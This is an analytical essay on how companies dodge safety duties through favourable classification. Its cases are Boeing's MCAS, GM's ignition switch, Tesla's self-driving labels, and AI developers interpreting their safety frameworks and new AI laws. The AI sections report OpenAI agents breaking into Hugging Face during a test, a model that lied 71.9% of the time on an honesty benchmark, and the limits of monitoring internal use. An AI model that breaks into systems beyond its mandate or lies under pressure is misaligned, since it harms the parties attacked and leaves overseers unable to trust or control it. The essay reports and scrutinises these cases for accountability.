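A company can avoid a safety test by redefining its product. If a battery pack counts as a component, and components are exempt from the fire test, its maker doesn't need to skip the test, weaken it or falsify data. Arguing over the classification also costs far less than redesigning the casing. If the classification turns out to be wrong, the company can call it an honest mistake, which makes a heavy penalty less likely.

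Companies often decide internally how to classify a product or test result, or negotiate the classification with the regulator. The people who would want the stricter classification, such as pilots or drivers, seldom take part. AI companies have similar discretion when they interpret their own safety frameworks, as do employers when they decide whether a law covers their hiring software. Some of the best-documented cases, however, involve planes and cars.

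### Boeing and the value of an old name

In 2011 Boeing responded to a more fuel-efficient Airbus by putting larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines sat higher and further forward, which made the 737 MAX tend to pitch its nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail.

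The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether the 737 MAX was airworthy, and a separate group within the agency decided how much training pilots of the previous 737 would need to fly it. According to facts Boeing admitted in a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2021), pilots could complete "Level B" training on a tablet within hours, while "Level D" generally required a full-flight simulator. Simulators cost millions of dollars, and airlines can lose revenue while their pilots train. If the FAA required no more than Level B, an airline that already flew 737s would save a lot by choosing the MAX over the Airbus.

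The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that Boeing promised customers minimal pilot retraining long before the FAA decided what training to require. In a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to pay $1 million per plane if pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. In July 2014, two years before the FAA's provisional decision, Boeing announced that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course.

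This goal affected other design choices. In a February 2013 email that Boeing later gave to Congress, an employee warned that making a backup way of estimating airspeed a standard feature would probably jeopardize Level B training.

A few months later, a Boeing team discussed what to call MCAS. According to an entry in the company's compliance database, "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money through changed manuals and training. The minutes from June 2013 recorded a warning of "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The team decided to keep using the name internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

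Boeing has a partial defence. The committee accepts that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. Boeing had also put an earlier version on a military tanker and treated it there as a "speed trim-type function", according to a meeting summary quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing Fought Lion Air On Proposed MAX Simulator Training Requirement*. Boeing says that it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new, and the committee confirms that some of the documents did so. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But Boeing's own 2013 minutes give cost and extra scrutiny as reasons for the wording.

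The tanker was also a poor precedent. Its MCAS used at least two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could move the stabilizer only once per activation. The MAX version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that these differences made MCAS a new feature that Boeing should have clearly pointed out to the FAA's technical staff.

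None of the 88 "issue papers" on features of the MAX produced during certification was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The wording may therefore have helped Boeing avoid this examination and the training that might have followed.

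In May 2015, the FAA's training group told superiors that Boeing's plan for computer-based training would probably be insufficient. It listed six systems that might require more training, but MCAS was not one of them. The FAA later accepted that Boeing had resolved its concerns about those six systems, and it did not require simulator training.

### How MCAS grew

MCAS originally activated only at high speed, in conditions rare on passenger flights, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly at lower speeds near a stall. To fix this, Boeing let MCAS activate at those speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

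Senior managers met to approve the redesign at 8 a.m. on March 30, 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Boeing says it told the FAA many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff observed this during test flights. But the FAA's training group did not learn of the change until after the first crash.

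Boeing also had test evidence that cast doubt on treating MCAS as a minor addition. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in time, but in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

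In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to push down the noses of two planes repeatedly until they crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had presented MCAS. A draft of that review found gaps in the information but no violation of the FAA's rules.

### What the criminal case covered

The criminal charge against Boeing was for hiding a fact that the FAA's training group needed, not for the choice of wording in 2013. It covered a conspiracy from about November 2016 to December 2018. In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots discovered the change to MCAS and concealed it from the group, according to a Justice Department statement that The Gate quotes. Boeing admitted this in 2021. A jury acquitted Forkner of related fraud charges in 2022.

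Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay a settlement and improve its compliance programme. In 2024 prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the government agreed to drop the charge. Boeing again admitted the facts and agreed to pay another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to invest at least $455 million in compliance, safety and quality.

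O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, saying he had no authority to reject the deal even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports. On March 31, 2026, a federal appeals court unanimously refused to revive the case, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The families' lawyer objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In May the court declined to rehear the appeals, Curley (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

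The fines from the two agreements total $487.2 million, not much more than Boeing might have owed Southwest alone if the FAA had required simulator training. Compensation and the worldwide grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more, but those costs arose because two planes crashed. A company that expects its product to work gives such costs little weight when it decides how to label it.

### General Motors and the inconvenient stall

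General Motors delayed a recall for years because of how it had labeled a fault, though it may never have planned to avoid the recall. An American carmaker must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that a car has a safety-related defect, and must then recall it. A fault that only annoys customers triggers neither duty. The company usually makes the first judgment about which kind of fault it has.

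The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could move the key out of "run", which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's own inquiry, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, found that engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 but treated it as a matter of "customer convenience". In 2005 GM told reporters that drivers could still control a stalled Cobalt. Staff had overlooked the effect on the airbags, which the inquiry blamed on their failure to understand "how the car was built".

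The lawyer Anton Valukas led the inquiry into GM's ignition switch. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014) explains that GM had a review committee of engineers from across the vehicle's systems, who were supposed to recognize when a problem in one part affected another. They did not do so in this case. The switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and Valukas could not identify anyone who had made the decisions, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014).

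Labeling the problem a convenience issue made it harder for GM to discover that the label was wrong. The label let GM weigh a fix against its price, and in 2005 engineers closed an internal inquiry because none of the proposed fixes made an "acceptable business case". The problem also got less attention than a safety defect would have. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team once tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

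GM could have corrected the label much earlier. In 2007 it had a copy of a Wisconsin state trooper's report that linked the switch to the airbags' failure to deploy in a fatal Cobalt crash. A GM engineer had also approved a stronger switch for later cars without changing the part number. GM's investigators struggled to understand why those cars didn't have the problem, but for years they didn't compare the two switches. An expert working for a dead driver's family compared them in 2013. GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch by February 2014, when it began recalling cars for the fault. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

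Valukas found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, although GM dismissed 15 employees. This finding warrants some caution because Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that the report omitted documents showing that GM's top managers had considered stalling a safety defect.

GM's choice of words also suggests that some employees knew a label could trigger a recall. GM avoided the word "stall" in its 2005 bulletin to dealers about the switch. An employee told the investigators that this was a "hot" word because it might suggest that the car needed a recall. In a 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA later made public, GM advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Lawyers often warn employees against careless language, so these choices don't prove that GM wanted to hide this fault,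 but engineers who avoid the words that define a recall are less likely to start one.

In May 2014 GM admitted to NHTSA that it had reported the defect too late and paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty. NHTSA had missed chances too, and in 2007 it declined to open an investigation that one of its officials had proposed. In a $900 million settlement with the Justice Department in 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from about the spring of 2012. As with Boeing, the criminal case concerned what the company concealed after some employees understood the danger, not the years in which it mislabeled the defect.

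### Tesla and the driver who must pay attention

California's rules for self-driving cars depend on a classification by the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but a human driver must monitor it at all times. California counts a car as autonomous only at Level 3 and above, where the system can do all the driving under specified conditions. In 2020, companies testing autonomous cars on public roads needed a permit and had to report collisions and file yearly counts of how often the system disengaged.

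Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving but has consistently told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that it is Level 2. In late 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that neither this system nor the simpler Autopilot was autonomous, according to Carscoops. Tesla said the same of a new feature for city streets, Muscle Cars & Trucks reported. As support, Tesla listed things the system could not reliably handle, including static objects, road debris and emergency vehicles. Kelley Blue Book notes that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had meanwhile told buyers and investors several times that the system would reach Level 5, which is full automation under all conditions.

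The DMV checked Tesla's description by watching several demonstrations and consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded that the system was Level 2. In a November 2020 demonstration, the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own", according to a DMV letter that TechYes quotes. The department later reopened the question, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving regulation process to be further examined by California DMV*, and said it would require permits if the system's capabilities came to meet the legal definition.

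An independent analysis published by Robohub agrees with Tesla that Full Self-Driving functions as driver assistance, because it needs an attentive human, but calls its name "very misleading". The analysis contrasts Tesla's customers, who mainly want to get somewhere, with Uber's test drivers, who were on the road to develop self-driving technology. In 2016 Uber argued that its cars in San Francisco needed no permit because humans monitored them, but the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Tesla's customers also helped to develop its system, however, by trying unfinished versions and supplying data on their performance, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Is Under Review By California's DMV For Claims About FSD* points out.

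Reclassifying Tesla's system would have been awkward for the DMV. A DMV spokesperson told InsideEVs that police can remove a vehicle from the road if it uses autonomous technology without a permit. Uber owned its test cars, but the police might have had to impound cars belonging to thousands of Tesla customers.

In December 2025 the California DMV ruled that Tesla's use of the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and violated state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The ruling concerned advertising and left the system at Level 2. As of March 2026, Tesla ran its Californian ride-hailing service under the same kind of permit as a limousine company, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Because the cars were Level 2, the service was not covered by the state's safety reporting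 rules for autonomous vehicles, which bind companies such as Waymo. Choosing the lower level reduces a company's reporting duties but does not remove them all, because a federal order has required reports of certain Level 2 crashes since 2021, though it covers fewer of them than for autonomous cars.

### When does a favourable label become avoidance?

A company can want a lighter duty and still label its product honestly. Companies often design products to fit a less demanding category, and this can make the products safer. If Boeing had kept MCAS weak, given it two sensors and shown that ordinary pilots could easily handle a failure, it would have had a reasonable case for Level B training. Instead, its team settled on the wording for MCAS in 2013, and Boeing kept it after making the system much more powerful.

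The three cases also differ in who could check the label. GM's committees classified the stalling largely on their own. The FAA could have overruled Boeing, but Boeing held the simulator result, and one of its own employees approved the wording on the FAA's behalf. In both cases, the company that benefited from the label also held much of the evidence against it. California's DMV could check Tesla's label more easily because it could observe the system on the road.

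A demonstration is weaker evidence of a system's SAE level than it seems, however, because the levels depend on the role a company designs its system to play. A system that rarely makes mistakes is still Level 2 if the driver has to supervise it. Drivers may pay less attention as the system improves, so supervision could become less reliable even though the Level 2 label remained correct. To judge whether the lighter rules still made sense, a regulator would need data on how well the car drives and how quickly real drivers notice and correct its errors.

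It is suspicious when a company describes a product differently to different audiences, but it does not always mean the company is evading a rule. Boeing used one description internally and another for outsiders, partly to avoid scrutiny. Tesla described its product modestly to the regulator and ambitiously to its customers. If the modest description is accurate, Tesla misled its customers but did not evade the permit rules.

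The clearest sign of avoidance is that a company keeps a label after learning something that contradicts it, and doesn't tell the regulator. Some GM employees had done this by 2012, and two Boeing pilots had by late 2016. Tesla would be doing the same if it designed a system to drive without supervision in California and still called it driver assistance to avoid needing a permit. Until a company does this, a regulator can seldom prove bad faith unless someone wrote down the reason for the label, as happened at Boeing.

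## Have AI companies avoided tests that would bind them?

There is no public proof that an AI company has dropped a test because it feared the result. But the man who led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework has described strong pressure to find that its models lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also interpreted their commitments in ways that spared them further obligations. Most disputes over these companies' conduct concern what a result required the company to do, rather than a missing test.

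### The pressure at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on the company's own framework. He explains the revision of that framework in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), published in February.

Anthropic's old policy paired capability thresholds with safeguards. Two of the higher thresholds concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ("CBRN-4") and the automation of AI research ("AI R&D-5"). The policy gave few details about the safeguards for these levels, but people generally took it to require Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing these thresholds within two years.

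Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed either threshold, it would therefore have had to stop or slow down alone. He expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good, since some competitors would have treated the pause as an opportunity.

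He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky was arguing for weaker commitments, so he had a reason to stress the harm the old ones did. But employees don't often say in public that their company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure, and his account fits the cost model, in which a very large *C* gives a company reason to avoid a bad result. His reassurance is harder to rely on, because many of these judgments are close and a company could resolve each one in its own favour without making any single unreasonable decision. People under pressure may also not notice how it affects them.

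### Does a skilled hacker also have to be autonomous?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it launched with a "High" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on three kinds of hacking test. For example, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI considered such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

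The dispute is over what the rating required. For High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misuse by outsiders and safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by sabotaging research. OpenAI must have the misalignment safeguards in place before it uses such a model internally on a large scale.

OpenAI did not apply that requirement. It said in the system card that it had recently realized the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such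 as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work.

The Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI could not show that a newer model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also thought the framework was unambiguous. OpenAI replied that the newer model had completed the full testing process, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

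The critics' reading seems stronger, though the framework's text gives OpenAI's some support. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the column that describes the risk, but the neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, contains no such condition. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to make that case in a formal safeguards report, rather than skip the requirement because it believed the model wasn't autonomous.

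The two readings assign the burden of proof differently. Critics read the safeguards as applying unless OpenAI rules out autonomy, while OpenAI reads them as applying only once it finds autonomy, for which it has no good test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026) that OpenAI was inconsistent. He praises the company for treating the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that out, and argues that it should have applied the same rule to autonomy.

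Some evidence in the system card also pointed towards autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test by the security company Irregular that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI was more cautious where its safeguards were ready. It had spent months building protections against misuse, so a High rating did not stop the launch. Its monitoring of internal use only reviewed activity after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal risks. One would expect this pattern if the burden of a duty influences how a company interprets its rules. OpenAI explains the difference by saying that misuse was the most immediate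 risk at this level of capability, which could also have led it to build those safeguards first.

### A break-in that might have met the top threshold

The argument about autonomy resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI said two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level, which would have obliged OpenAI to pause their development. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this but promised a technical report.

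Johnston accepted that the wording left room for dispute. The framework requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and those used in the break-in may not have been severe enough. A model can also qualify as Critical by carrying out a novel attack from start to finish given only a general goal, which seems closer to what happened. But that also depends on what counts as novel and how well Hugging Face had protected itself, both of which are matters of judgment.

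On August 7, OpenAI said it had assessed Sol as High, not Critical, and that Astra had played no part in the break-in. On September 1, it said Astra was the first model it had rated Critical, so it had not given that rating to the other unreleased model. Its evidence on Astra was in one respect stronger than what outsiders knew about the break-in. OpenAI said Astra had fully compromised a hardened browser and, separately, gained complete control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI may therefore have applied a consistent, demanding standard to all three models, but outsiders would need the other unreleased model's test results to check this.

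The break-in makes it harder to argue that these newer models lacked autonomy, since they had reportedly worked for days without human direction. It does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But OpenAI had reason to worry about its tests of long-running models. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that one such model had failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's existing evaluations had not caught these failures, so it paused access to the model and developed new evaluations.

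### Google's week without a safety report

Google's dispute was about whether an upgrade needed new tests. On February 12, 2026, it released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing power on hard questions. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google published no safety results with the new version. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published in 2025, covered an earlier version of the mode.

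Gallagher, writing about the Midas Project's investigations, quotes Google's promise to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had presented those evaluations the previous November. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the release was safe.

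A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it became known that the new Deep Think was a way of running this model. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement but still said the improvement did not technically trigger its framework's requirements. He found that position and the delay unacceptable.

The results were mostly reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that in a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, the model reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. It did reach the earlier alert threshold for cybersecurity, as Gemini 3 Pro had. Deep Think mode performed considerably worse on cyber tasks than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its extra computing cost, and it seemed no more capable even with a large budget.

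Other results showed clear gains. On a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times a human reference level. In one task the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. It also solved three tests of situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google judged that the model remained below the alert threshold in both areas, but gains like these are a good reason not to rely on an older model's evaluations.

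Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, partly defended Google while people still thought Deep Think ran on the older model. He argued that anyone willing to build the right software around a model and pay for enough computing could already get such results, so releasing the mode probably changed little. He thought the real problem was that companies did not account for computing budgets in their safety tests. Mowshowitz replied that if outsiders could easily reproduce the improvement, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro that way from the start, and if they couldn't, the new mode needed its own tests. Brown's argument was also weaker once people learned that the underlying model had changed.

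It is unclear when Google ran the full evaluation. If Google finished it before February 12, it already had favourable results and was only slow to publish them. If not, it released the mode based on narrower checks and an older model's results. Google has been slow to publish before. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, and that Google had not answered questions about whether outside government institutes had tested it.

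### xAI's limit on lying

The xAI case is simpler because the model's published score exceeded the company's published limit. According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI adopted in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will say things it believes are false. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

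This makes some sense, since a coding model spends less time answering questions like those in MASK. But an exemption for coding is hard to justify if the limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Gallagher notes that this risk may be greater when a model can act on a computer. Developers may also rely on a coding model to report honestly what it changed or whether its tests passed. The excuse would be more convincing if xAI had written the exemption into the framework before it knew the score.

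xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and says it was just below the threshold. Because the limit applies to lying, the comparison makes sense only if the model lied 49% of the time. An honesty rate of 49% would leave room for the model to have lied in up to 51% of cases, which would be over the limit.

A score one point under a limit is, on its own, weak evidence of manipulation. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could easily move a score near 50% by three points in either direction. If xAI ran the test several times and could choose which score to report, a model with a true rate slightly above 50% would have a good chance of passing. There is no evidence that xAI did this, but a single published percentage would not show whether it had.

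### Companies that acted without proof

Companies have also accepted duties before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, the third of its AI Safety Levels, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a large randomized trial.

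These protections required Anthropic to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. It had to add filters to its products, run them cheaply enough, and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something very like its policy. He describes the goal as ambitious but achievable, unlike the safeguards for the higher thresholds.

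OpenAI has treated its most capable models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although its test results are mixed. In the GPT-5.3-Codex evaluations, every model scored below the median expert on questions about fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert on virology questions. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers so that they do not hide the model's knowledge. This makes a High rating more likely, which is the opposite of the effect of narrowing a test.

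Once a company has built the safeguards, however, rating the next model High is much less of a burden. The protections OpenAI had developed for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also covered GPT-5-Codex, according to its *GPT-5-Codex System Card*. Neither company had to stop developing or selling its models because of these decisions. The decisions show that companies will sometimes act under uncertainty when the duty is manageable, but they are weak evidence of what a company would do if the duty threatened its business, the situation Karnofsky describes.

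Astra is a better test case, because OpenAI's response to it was more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold, as was its largest planned training run. Monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covered.

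The case is less reassuring for two reasons. First, the Hugging Face break-in had made OpenAI's security a public issue only weeks earlier, so failing to act would have been unusually risky. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in response to that incident, not to Astra's test results. Second, OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical. By then it had new security requirements in place and considered Astra's safeguards sufficient, so the rating did not force another halt. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to complete the evaluation, but a company could also delay an unwelcome rating until it was ready to comply.

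### What outsiders can infer

A company's finding that a model is safe deserves less trust when the opposite finding would have hurt the company. Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous ability (all the numbers here are invented). A careful company detects it 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of safe models. A company under pressure detects it only 40% of the time and wrongly flags 1%. If the careful company clears a model, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 3%. If the company under pressure clears it, the chance is still about 13%, although the two announcements might be identical. But a finding of danger is credible from either company. If the one under pressure flags a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 91%.

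Outsiders can narrow this uncertainty when a company publishes details. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87%, against 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was only about 3 successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI also considered other evidence.

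Readers can check some changes to the tests. OpenAI added four difficult scenarios to its simulated network attacks for the GPT-5.3-Codex evaluation. The older model failed all four, which reduced its pass rate from 73% to 53%. If a pass rate determines whether safeguards apply, adding difficult tasks can keep a model below the threshold. But a test also needs difficult tasks to distinguish the most capable models, and OpenAI rated the new model High despite the additions. Because OpenAI published each scenario's result, readers can recalculate the rate without the four new scenarios.

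Similarly, OpenAI disclosed that it had run only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, and its score would have been about 92% if it had solved the missing six every time, or about 77% if it had always failed them. No one can make this calculation for a test that a company planned, dropped and never mentioned. Even if a former employee revealed such a test, outsiders would still need to know whether the company dropped it because it was broken or because its result might have triggered obligations.

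The known disputes are also a poor guide to how common avoidance is. Campaign groups look for broken promises rather than kept ones, and can find them only when a company has published enough for them to compare its conduct with its commitments. After the Deep Think release, Calvin complained that companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny while those that publish nothing get "a free pass". Critics could challenge xAI over Grok Code Fast 1 only because the company had published both a limit and a score.

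## Which AI laws leave room to avoid a test?

Until 2026, an AI company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. On January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) made it unlawful for the largest developers to break their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union goes further by requiring safety tests. Researchers have measured the effect on testing of only one of these five laws, New York City's older and narrower law on hiring software.

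| Law | What triggers the duty | Who establishes this | If the company runs no test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer | Usually a violation only if its own framework promised the test | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | The developer | As in California, unless the regulator adds rules | $1 million per violation, possibly more for repeats |
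| Illinois (from 2027, main duties from 2028) | Much as in California | The developer | As in California, but an outside auditor checks every year | A separate maximum for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The developer, or the Commission | A violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Software that plays a decisive part in hiring or promotion | The employer | A violation, if the software is covered | $1,500 per violation |

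### California enforces what companies promise

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

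The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. But the company chooses the thresholds, the tests and how much effort to put into them.

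When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, along with the results. The developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised, but it has nothing to summarize for a test its framework never called for.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation, so *L* is very small in the cost model. Even if the state caught every violation, a $1 million fine would outweigh the cost of a duty only if that cost were lower, and delaying a frontier model by a few weeks surely costs more. However, a company might commit several violations at once, and the publicity could hurt it more than the fines. Developers below the revenue limit must publish a simpler report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

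SB 53 probably does more to raise *q* because it protects employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. These employees are the most likely to know that the company dropped a promised test.

An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes a reasonable argument for letting companies write the rules at first. Companies have much of the technical expertise, and a government that fixes detailed rules too early may be stuck with ineffective ones. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later, but that requires companies to run tests that could have unfavorable results.

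### Why a vague promise is safer than a detailed one

A law that enforces a company's own safety framework discourages the detailed promises that would let outsiders notice a weak test. Suppose one company's framework promises to use at least 50 million tokens per task in every hacking evaluation, and another's promises only "appropriate" hacking evaluations. If both companies rush and use 10 million, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although their tests were equally weak.

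The first company could also have amended its framework before the test. SB 53 allows this at any time, provided the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also lists ten topics the framework must address, but a company can address a topic without committing to much.

Anthropic keeps its legal commitments separate from its voluntary ones. California can enforce the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates to December 19, 2025, but the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anthropic says the voluntary policy reflects its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. The company also says in the policy that it wants to keep it focused on the most important measures rather than expand it to cover every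 obligation.

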